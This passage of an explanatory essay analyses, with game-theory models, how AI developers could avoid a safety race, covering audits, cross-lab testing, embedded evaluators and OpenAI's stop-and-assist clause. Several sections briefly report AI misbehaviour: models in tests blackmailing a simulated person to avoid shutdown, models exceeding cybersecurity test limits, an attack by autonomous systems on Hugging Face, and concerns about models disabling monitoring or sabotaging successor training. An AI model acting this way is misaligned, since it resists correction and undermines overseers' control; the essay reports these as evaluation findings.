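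A known last round would also be a problem. If two developers knew which system would be the last before AGI, neither would have anything to lose by defecting on that one. They would then have no reason to cooperate on the system before it either, and so on back to the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people rarely reason this way, and that in long games with a fixed end they behave much as if the end were unknown until the final few rounds. That is mildly reassuring, but a company that believed it was one step from AGI might still defect, because it would think it was in those final rounds.

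Experiments support this idea. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many laboratory studies and found that people are more likely to cooperate when the payoffs and the chance of further rounds make cooperation sustainable. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against computer opponents. In the first round, 9.5% cooperated when the chance of another round was 10%, compared with 76% when it was 70%. The chance of another round affected cooperation much more than it does in experiments where people play one another. The researchers think this is because their participants had less need to guess what the opponent would do. If so, doubt about the other side weakens cooperation even when the future is valuable enough to support it. The stakes in such experiments are tiny by a company's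 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how AI developers would behave.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a threat of the same kind sustains restraint in the middle range of danger. Both firms keep pace with safety research until one stops doing so, and then both race forever. The threat is believable because racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races. Patience also helps, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers it would meet later in a race. But the punishment is itself careless development, so if the threat fails and the firms carry it out, the public suffers along with them.

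When developers can respond to each other, their incentive to cooperate depends on more than trusting a rival to be careful. Askell and colleagues explain that a developer's incentive grows with the chance that its rival will cooperate if the developer does and defect if the developer doesn't. A rival that would be careful in any case gives a profit-seeking developer no reason to be careful in return.

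### How trust grows and collapses

Trust and payoffs affect each other. A law that lowers c for both developers makes each less tempted to defect, which gives each more reason to trust the other. If the law covers only one developer, that developer has less to gain by defecting but no new reason to expect the other to cooperate. A strict rule in one country may therefore do little to reassure a developer whose main competitor is elsewhere.

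A change in trust can also reinforce itself. Suppose two developers each need p to be above 1/2 to cooperate, and they trust each other at 0.6, so both cooperate. Then one hears a rumour that the other has shortened its safety tests. Its trust in the other drops to 0.4, and it now does better to cut its own tests. The other developer notices, loses trust as well, and cuts its tests too, even if the rumour was false.

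The process can run the other way. A developer that lets a doubtful rival see its testing may raise that rival's trust from 0.4 to 0.6. The rival then has a reason to cooperate, and when it visibly does so, the first developer has more reason to continue. This is why Askell and colleagues consider openness about intentions and conduct so important, and the later part of their paper covers strategies for building on it. But trust can build this way only if a exceeds c, in a single round or over the whole series. If it doesn't, the more a developer trusts its rival to cooperate, the more it expects to gain by defecting.

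Fernández Domingos and Han saw something like both spirals in their online race game. Players were more likely to switch to Safe if their rival had just chosen it, and after both had chosen Unsafe, they tended to keep choosing it. A player's own previous choice did not reliably predict the next one once the researchers accounted for the rival's choice and the state of the race. Players who began with Unsafe also chose it more often later, though this pattern was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. It could be a lasting effect of a bad start, or some people may be more aggressive throughout.

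Unforgiving strategies do worse when mistakes happen. In the repeated game with an 80% chance of another round, suppose each round also carries a 10% chance that an innocent error looks like a betrayal and sets off permanent defection. The value of cooperating then falls from 15 to about 12. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness because it can stop one misreading from starting a downward spiral and can help developers get out of one.

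The best amount of forgiveness depends on the other players. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A program called Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. In a close replication about twenty years later, Tit for Tat finished fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

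### Close rivals and valuable prizes

Cooperation is harder when several developers are close to the front. A company three years ahead gains little by skipping a month of tests, but for a company two weeks ahead, skipping them could decide whether it keeps its lead. Close competition therefore raises c. It also lowers p, because each developer knows that its rivals are tempted to skip tests too. Armstrong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model.

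A developer with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, but one that is far behind may grow reckless, as players who fell behind tended to do in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

Cooperation is also harder if winning is worth far more than coming second, since this raises c and lowers b. Enmity between developers also lowers b, because a careful developer then minds losing to a careless rival more. Askell and colleagues suggest that developers could agree on steps to avoid a close race, and cite the stop-and-assist promise in OpenAI's Charter.

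A leader that slows down for safety risks less if it can quickly resume racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival can slow to the pace of safety research until the rival catches up, then race again. If the rival never slows down, the leader earns about 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start, a loss of about 1.5%. A profit-seeking firm certain that its rival wouldn't slow down would still race from the start, but a small chance that the rival would slow down in return could make the attempt worthwhile.

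### When developers cannot see what their rivals do

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by treating cooperation as all or nothing and defection as deliberate, and by assuming that each side perfectly understands what the other does and says. In practice, companies may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement, so there may be no clear breach to punish.

The paper argues that its use of a one-shot game makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. That is fair, since the game leaves out repeated interaction. But the game also assumes perfect observation, which makes the prospects look better than they are, because threats and rewards are weaker when developers are unsure what the others have done.

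In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop a dangerous technology at full speed and can each stop only once, permanently. The outcome depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, both stop by a definite point. After that point, each prefers to stop as long as the other does too, and a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and follow. If the news is slow enough, it is also possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so each may wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.

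They then let each firm doubt whether its rival is rational, or is instead a company that will never stop. In a version where both firms would be better off stopping at once, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other:

- With low trust, they always race until disaster.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, and either outcome can sustain itself.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

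In Askell and colleagues' model, a developer cooperates if its trust exceeds the threshold. Here, by contrast, there is a wide middle range of trust in which cooperation is possible but not certain, and the firms still need some way to settle on the better outcome.

More transparency can even do harm in this middle zone. When detection becomes somewhat faster, a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and this can eliminate the outcome in which both stop at once. Even faster detection restores that outcome. So a modest improvement in monitoring might not help, even if very good monitoring would. This result depends on the assumption that a firm can't restart after stopping, but real companies usually can.

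### More than two developers

Most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a later model of a race to AGI, also assumes two identical players, but acknowledges that the real race may include more players who are unequally exposed to the danger.

Extra players matter most if a single careless developer can spoil the result for everyone. If cooperation in the stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2 succeeds only when every rival cooperates, a developer with one rival needs to be just over 50% confident that the rival will cooperate. With four rivals that decide independently, 50% confidence in each gives only a 1 in 16 chance that all of them cooperate. The developer needs to be about 84% confident in each, because 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. With nine rivals, it needs to be about 93% confident in each.

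Developers' decisions may not be independent, since companies watch one another and follow the same news. If one developer's good conduct persuades the rest, the odds are better than these figures, but one breach could also set off many. Cooperation also doesn't always require every developer. If a small company is years behind, the leaders may be able to cooperate without it, at least until it catches up.

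Good information about what other firms are doing also makes a large number of firms less of an obstacle to cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh explain that their argument for stopping under perfect observation works for any number of firms. The first firm to stop knows that the others will see it, the next knows the same, and this continues until the last firm prefers to stop as well. But every firm has to be rational and visible, and with many developers, a single exception is enough to make the argument fail.

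### When developers disagree about the danger

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a matrix like Askell and colleagues' to examine the view that countries should race to build AGI. They represent that view with a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 2, but say that only the ranking matters. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides race. They reject this view because it leaves out much of the danger that racing creates, including for the winner. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but do not find such certainty plausible.

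Their argument carries over to companies, and a little algebra shows how far it goes. Suppose that a race by either developer or by both carries a danger worth x to each of them. Subtract x from b, c and d, because even a careful developer suffers if its rival causes a disaster. As long as x is below 1, racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. Above 1 the game becomes a stag hunt, and cooperation pays when

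p > 2 / (x + 1).

The developer needs trust of more than 1/2 if x is 3, but only more than 1/4 if x is 7. A shared danger therefore makes cooperation easier, but it doesn't by itself protect a careful developer from a careless one. Since the danger lowers b and d equally, a developer that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing. This would change if its own restraint greatly reduced the danger.

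Suppose one developer puts x at 3 and the other at 0.5. The first, more cautious developer would cooperate if it trusted its rival enough. The second sees an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and defects. If the cautious developer knows this, its trust should be close to zero, and it defects too. In a single round, one developer's low estimate of the danger is therefore enough to make both race.

Askell and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of their factors. A company that thinks the danger is small sees less downside to taking advantage of a careful rival. The careful rival then has less reason to expect cooperation, and more to fear if the other company gets ahead. Askell and colleagues propose correcting mistaken beliefs about risk, which would solve the problem if evidence could bring the two companies' estimates together. If the evidence is too weak for that, a fine or a liability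 rule could still give the less worried company a reason to be careful. It would lower c, the payoff from taking advantage of a careful rival, even if the company didn't change its mind about the danger.

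## How developers could come to trust one another

The 2019 paper ends with four strategies that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. Askell and colleagues thought each would help with at least one of the five factors that favour cooperation and would probably not harm the others much. They kept the strategies general because even a good proposal can backfire if people carry it out badly.

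### Correcting false beliefs

One strategy is to correct mistakes about what developers stand to gain or lose. Askell and colleagues name three such mistakes: believing that companies can safely ignore safety and security risks, overestimating how much their interests conflict, and believing that doing better than a rival matters more than doing well.

The last mistake can remove a developer's reason to cooperate. In the stag hunt from the worked example, with a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1, a developer cooperates if its trust is above 1/2. Now suppose it cares only about how far ahead of its rival it finishes. If both are careful or both cut corners, they finish level and each scores 0. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival finishes 2 ahead, and one that is careful against a rival that cuts corners finishes 2 behind. Cutting corners is now better whatever the rival does, even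 though the technology and the market are the same.

Developers can also build trust by making their private concerns about safety public together. Two developers may both worry about safety while each assumes the other doesn't. After a joint public statement, each knows that the other is worried, and that the other knows it is worried too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Askell and colleagues give the Asilomar principles as an example, though they admit that such commitments were still abstract.

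This strategy fails when the discouraging belief is true. If a rival really would gain by cutting corners, accurate information makes cooperation less likely. A company also gives up almost nothing by signing a statement, so a signature is weak evidence of how it will behave.

### Working on shared problems

Joint research can change the payoffs. If several companies develop a quick test for a dangerous flaw, a developer saves less time by skipping it, which lowers c. A careful developer also falls less far behind a careless one, which raises b. Researchers who work together learn what each other's companies are doing, so they have less reason to assume the worst. Askell and colleagues suggested common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research, mathematical methods for verifying what a system can do, and defences against the misuse of AI-generated images and video.

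Companies did little of this in 2019. Their research ideas and code were hard to separate from their product plans, and managers were often reluctant to publish early. Antitrust law limits what competitors may do together, and some systems are risky to share even for study. OpenAI had just tried sharing GPT-2 with a few research partners while releasing it to the public in stages. The authors hoped such experiments would make joint work on risky systems safer.

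Shared research would not help much if companies contributed only work irrelevant to their products. Even a real advance might not make anyone safer, because in Trager's model developers can use better safety methods to build more powerful systems at the same level of risk.

### Opening up in steps

Developers also need to see some of what their rivals do. A company can publish the principles behind its decisions, explain why it released a system or held it back, admit visitors to its labs, or pay outsiders to find flaws. Askell and colleagues expected this openness to increase trust and to reduce both the fear of being exploited and the temptation to exploit others. They note that some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason to refuse strict rules on autonomous weapons.

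They nevertheless reject full transparency as a goal. Companies should not release private data or systems that are easy to misuse, and they may reasonably protect code tied to their own infrastructure. Publishing everything would not guarantee accountability, because outsiders could have every number inside a neural network and still not know why it behaves as it does or how carefully its developer tested it.

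The paper recommends that developers increase openness gradually, each in response to the other. Suppose two developers each have ten pieces of information about their safety work. Receiving a piece is a gain of 2 and handing one over is a loss of 1, so each developer gains 10 from a complete exchange. If they exchange everything at once, a developer that withholds its own information gains 20. But a developer that cheats in the first round gains only 2 if they exchange one piece at a time and stop as soon as either cheats.

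(Askell and colleagues credit part of this benefit, greater confidence that the other side will cooperate, to "shared downside". By their own definitions it belongs under high trust.)

No company has a reason to hand over the tenth piece, because they all know it is the last. The exchange can also fail if each company chooses to reveal only what looks good.

### Rewarding high standards

The remaining strategy is to give developers incentives to be careful. These could include public praise or criticism, money from governments or philanthropists, legal penalties, and things AI developers particularly want, such as early access to new computing hardware. Askell and colleagues thought well-designed incentives could improve all five factors at once.

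Two examples from electronics, which OpenAI used in its summary of the paper, show how standards can build trust. Manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell their products in the European Union, so none had much to fear from a competitor that kept using it. Makers of USB connectors follow the standard because a plug of any other shape fits almost nothing. AI safety standards are more like the solder rule than the USB standard. A chatbot works with other software even if its developer skipped half the safety tests, so someone has to check that developers run them.

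Incentives fail when whoever hands them out can't tell careful companies from careless ones. A prize for publishing safety research, for instance, would go to the company that publishes the most, which may not be the one that tests its own systems best.

### The windfall clause

A company can also create an incentive for itself. Askell and colleagues mention agreements to share the gains from winning an AI race, and cite work that the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe was then preparing. In *The Windfall Clause*, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers make a binding promise to give away part of any extreme profits for the benefit of humanity. They defined extreme profits relative to the world economy. One per cent of annual world output is now more than a trillion dollars, which no company has ever earned in a year.

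Companies have more reason to make this promise before anyone knows who will win. At that stage, each company thinks it unlikely that it will ever have to pay, so the promise costs little and may earn goodwill from employees, governments and the public. A company that has already won would have far more to lose by signing.

The clause lowers c, the value of winning by cutting corners, but it may also lower a. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. If these payoffs are profits and each developer must give away half of anything above 2, c falls to 3.5 and a falls to 2.5. Cutting corners is still more profitable in a single round. This would be true under any clause that took less than all of the extra profit, because a developer that earns more also keeps more. But the temptation, c − a, halves from 2 to 1. If the game is repeated, cooperating with a grim-trigger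 player is now more profitable than cutting corners when the chance of another round is above 40%, instead of 50%.

A commitment to share wealth could do more if developers care where the money goes. A company that fears a rival's wealth and power has less to fear if the rival must give much of that wealth away. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, this reduces enmity, so the leader can take more precautions without being overtaken.

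The clause would fail if the winning company could avoid paying. The company might hide its profits or move them to a firm that never signed, and if it earned a trillion dollars a year, it might be too powerful for any court to enforce the clause. It might also change the promise before the profits arrive. From 2019 OpenAI had a related arrangement that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

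### Claims that outsiders can check

In April 2020 Brundage and more than fifty co-authors from thirty organisations published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Many companies had adopted ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked how developers could make verifiable claims, which are statements that are precise enough to be false and can be tested against evidence. One of their examples was a developer that wants to know whether its competitors follow good practice or cut corners.

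They proposed ten mechanisms:

| Type | Mechanism | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party audits | An outsider's judgement, based partly on confidential material |
| Institutional | Red teaming | Deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Payment for people who report flaws |
| Institutional | Incident sharing | Reports of failures from which others can learn |
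| Software | Audit trails | Records for tracing how a failure came about |
| Software | Interpretability | Explanations of why a system behaves as it does |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Ways to use or examine data without exposing it |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Chips that protect data and can help prove which program ran |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | A detailed account of the computation a project used |
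| Hardware | Computing power for academics | The means for universities to check companies' results |

Some of these mechanisms are now common. Leading developers routinely attack their own models before releasing them, and the US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme in 2024 that gives researchers access to computing power. The mechanisms from which a rival could learn most about a developer's conduct have made less progress.

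Developers could use third-party auditors to check one another's claims. Suppose a company claims that its model does not secretly work against the people who built it. An auditor first has to turn this into a testable claim, such as that the model never tried to disable its monitoring during several months of internal use. The company then provides its records and lets the auditor run further tests, and the auditor publishes a conclusion without revealing trade secrets. Rivals don't see the evidence, so they have to trust the auditor.

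How far a good result should raise the rival's trust depends on how often a careless developer would get one too. Suppose the rival's trust is 40%, it needs more than 50% to cooperate, and a careful developer passes the audit 90% of the time. If a careless developer would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the rival's trust to 75%:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If the audit is so narrow that a careless developer passes 70% of the time, a pass raises trust only to 46%, and the rival still defects. An auditor's access therefore affects both the quality of its report and whether anyone has reason to change their behaviour because of it.

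In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and pay for audits. By November 2025, outside testing was part of OpenAI's normal practice. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add to the evidence for them.

**Incident sharing.** A company that says it learns from its failures can support the claim by describing them. But disclosure is also a collective action problem, because everyone benefits from knowing what went wrong elsewhere, while the company that discloses gets the bad publicity. A company that reports twenty incidents looks worse than one that reports none. The Partnership on AI opened a public database of AI incidents in November 2020, but it relies heavily on press coverage, so it can't capture near misses that never become public.

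Developers now disclose some failures. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes involve lowering a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities, so checking a safety claim can also create a danger. A rival cannot tell from the disclosure how many other incidents there were.

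**Measuring computing power.** Suppose a developer claims that it has not trained anything larger than its latest public model. One way an auditor can estimate the computation used to train a model is from its size and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the text. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations.

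An auditor can also start from the chips and estimate how many operations they performed. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the declared models account for only 2 × 10²⁵, about a third of the work is unexplained, and the auditor can ask what else the chips were doing.

Brundage and colleagues wanted at least one laboratory to measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. OpenAI published GPT-3's training computation a month later, but in March 2023 it withheld the figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Governments have asked for some of this information. The European Union, for example, requires developers to notify regulators when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations.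 The notice indicates the model's size, but not how much of the company's computing power went into testing.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards to allow the testing. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their findings on 27 August.

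OpenAI's researchers found that the Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more things up.

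Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of their tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Most models from both companies sometimes agreed too readily with users, including users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. In contrived situations that gave the models a strong motive and a clear opportunity, all of them at least occasionally tried to blackmail a simulated person to avoid being shut down.

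Each company let a competitor look for faults and publish them, which is a more credible signal than signing a statement of principles because it carries more risk. It is also a good example of the step-by-step openness that Askell and colleagues recommended, and it showed that cooperation on safety can survive a business dispute. Earlier that August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still provide access for safety evaluations.

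The comparison was rough because each company had developed its tests on its own models, so it knew how to get the best out of them and may already have trained them to avoid the faults it was looking for. It is also hard to tell from artificial situations how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. More importantly for a rival, the exercise tested only finished models that anyone could already pay to use. A developer worried about a race also needs to know what happened before those models were finished and what is coming next.

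### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outsiders have tested models for years, but usually just before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this is too late. A company may use a model internally for a long time before selling it, and some of the worst failures could happen then, such as the model tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

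Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 12 September Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, promising evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's pledge had apparently prompted OpenAI's, the kind of upward spiral that Askell and colleagues hoped for.

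The arrangement that followed was more modest. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised them whatever each assessment needs from a list that includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

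Apollo planned to send six people for four months to examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind in 2020. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building all such assessments around trying to verify or refute a developer's safety claims.

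METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Another METR assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help monitor and correct models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

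Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the staff, whom it must approve.

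Transluce controls its own report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

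If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go straight to the committee if the other routes are not enough. The committee, which will receive the unredacted report, is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the organisation under assessment. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

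Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

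A dispute about scope soon followed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might not be able to reach a conclusion. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI understood the job to be "one part of one model's training". A careless developer might pass an audit that narrow almost as easily as a careful one. But the public knows about the problem because Apollo kept the right to describe the limits of its work, and that right may prove to be one of the most valuable parts of the agreement.

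### What a rival still cannot see

A developer deciding whether to keep up its own safety work would like to know how much its rivals are skipping, but none of these arrangements measures that. Transluce may find that OpenAI's tests miss certain kinds of deception, and METR may find failures that OpenAI's monitoring overlooked. But a gap in testing might mean that the company dropped a test to save time or that it never thought of the test. To tell the difference, an assessor would need to compare the safety work a company planned with the work it did, and see how much staff, time and computing power it gave to each part. An agreement limited to one training run or one set of tests is unlikely to provide that information.

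The findings will also arrive late. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo's four months end later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Allowing that time is sensible for security flaws, but in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a long delay before rivals learn of a breach can make restraint collapse. A developer could release several new models before its competitors read about the testing of an earlier one.

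Building trust is even harder with unreleased models, because the evidence that would reassure a rival could also help it catch up. Anthropic shared such evidence with METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw performance data for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

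However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers.

METR could still disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Publishing such a judgement is useful to regulators and the public, but its effect on a competitor is less certain. The competitor learns that Anthropic may be speeding up, which is a reason to hurry, but doesn't get the evidence it would need to judge the size of Anthropic's lead. In November, OpenAI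 released data on how well its models predict text, a step Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. The data give rivals one measure of OpenAI's progress, but not a list of what its unreleased models can do.

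## OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and assist a rival

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead. This goes further than sharing research or admitting auditors. The promise takes up only a few lines, and people call it the stop-and-assist clause, or sometimes the merge-and-assist clause.

### The wording

In its Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but suggested that it might typically step in once the project had a "better-than-even chance" of succeeding within two years.

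The promise applies only once a rival is close to building AGI. Until then, OpenAI is free to compete, so the clause doesn't address companies that skimp on testing today's products.

The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned", but the term presumably means that the project shares OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Being "safety-conscious" is a separate and fairly modest condition, since a company can be conscious of a danger without having it under control. A careful laboratory building AGI to strengthen a single government might be safety-conscious but not value-aligned, while a public-spirited university group with poor security might have the opposite problem.

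It is also unclear when a project "comes close". OpenAI gave no test for its definition of AGI and did not say whether manual work counts. The trigger it suggested, which it said only "might be" the condition, helps a little by turning closeness into a probability. But two forecasters could see the same evidence and put the chance at 30% and 60%, and OpenAI did not say whose estimate would decide.

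The words "before we do" are ambiguous in a close race. They could refer to who comes close to building AGI first or to who will probably build it first. Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 55% chance. On the first reading, the promise applies if the rival passed 50% before OpenAI did. On the second, the promise no longer applies if the rival passed 50% early but has since fallen behind. The first half of the sentence is about coming close, which supports the first reading, but OpenAI could reasonably argue for either.

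Case-by-case agreements need the rival's consent. OpenAI has therefore promised to negotiate, without committing itself to any particular kind or amount of help.

In the Charter's next section, on technical leadership, OpenAI writes that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating good policy and safety alone would not give it enough influence. The two commitments are compatible in principle, since OpenAI would try to lead and, if it failed, would help the project that was ahead. A developer at the cutting edge also has more to offer the project it assists. But a company that has spent years hiring and building to be first will find it hard to stop in the last two years, and its attempt to lead adds to the race it was worried about.

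### How the promise could slow a race

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of OpenAI and wants to spend eight months on safety tests. If OpenAI keeps racing, the developer would lose its lead by finishing the tests, so it has a reason to stop them after five months. If OpenAI stops competing, the developer can finish the tests, and they may take less than eight months if OpenAI also lends it staff and chips.

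The promise could also make losing the race less bad for OpenAI. A company that expects to contribute to the winner's work, and believes that the winner has good aims, has less reason to take risks to overtake it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this means lower enmity and a longer lead. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the leader has lower exposure, because it loses less by being careful.

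Much of the benefit would come before the trigger, since a developer that believes the promise can plan long tests in advance. But the promise could also make developers hurry more in the earlier part of the race, because the first to come close to AGI wins the help of a major competitor. The safety condition reduces this danger, because a developer that neglected safety to get there first might disqualify itself, but only if OpenAI would refuse to help a careless leader.

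The Charter's promise is also one-sided. It reassures the companies ahead of OpenAI, but when OpenAI leads, it would need the same promise from the companies behind to have the same reassurance.

### Who would decide, and about which rival

The promise is most likely to apply when one rival is clearly ahead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that is when a race is least dangerous. Now suppose that OpenAI and two rivals each have a 40% chance of building AGI within two years. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. AGI is then very likely, and the race is as close as it could be, but no project has a better-than-even chance and the suggested trigger is not met. (Real developers learn from one another, so their chances are not independent and the 78% is probably too high. The problem remains at any figure above 50%.)

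Two rivals might also qualify at once. OpenAI wrote the clause for a single project and gave no rule for choosing between two. It could help the leading developer, which would lengthen that developer's lead and give it more time for precautions. If OpenAI helped both, they would keep racing each other with more resources. OpenAI might also conclude that it can't stop competing while two others are still competing.

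To apply the trigger, OpenAI would have to know how much progress its rivals had made. Rivals have good reasons to withhold this information, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's 2026 assessment show. A rival that wanted OpenAI's help might instead exaggerate its progress.

Most of the people who would decide whether OpenAI should help a competitor also have duties to the investors who would lose if it did. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new legal structure, counts eleven directors on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Nine of them also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026.

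### Whether OpenAI would keep its word

OpenAI gave up very little by making the promise in 2018, when it was a non-profit with nothing to sell, but it would give up the most when it had to keep the promise. The windfall clause has the same weakness.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, gives an idea of how much the cost of keeping the promise has grown. In October 2025 the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners warned that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The warrant and the stake also give it a reason not to help a competitor. If OpenAI stopped competing,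 the Foundation would probably lose much of the money it plans to spend on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, so even a director who cared only about the public could find the choice hard.

A rival can work all this out and will discount the promise accordingly. Suppose the leader values finishing after full tests at 10, finishing after rushed tests at 6 because of the added danger, and losing its place to OpenAI at 2. Let q be the probability it gives to OpenAI's keeping the promise. Full tests are the better choice when

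10q + 2(1 − q) > 6,
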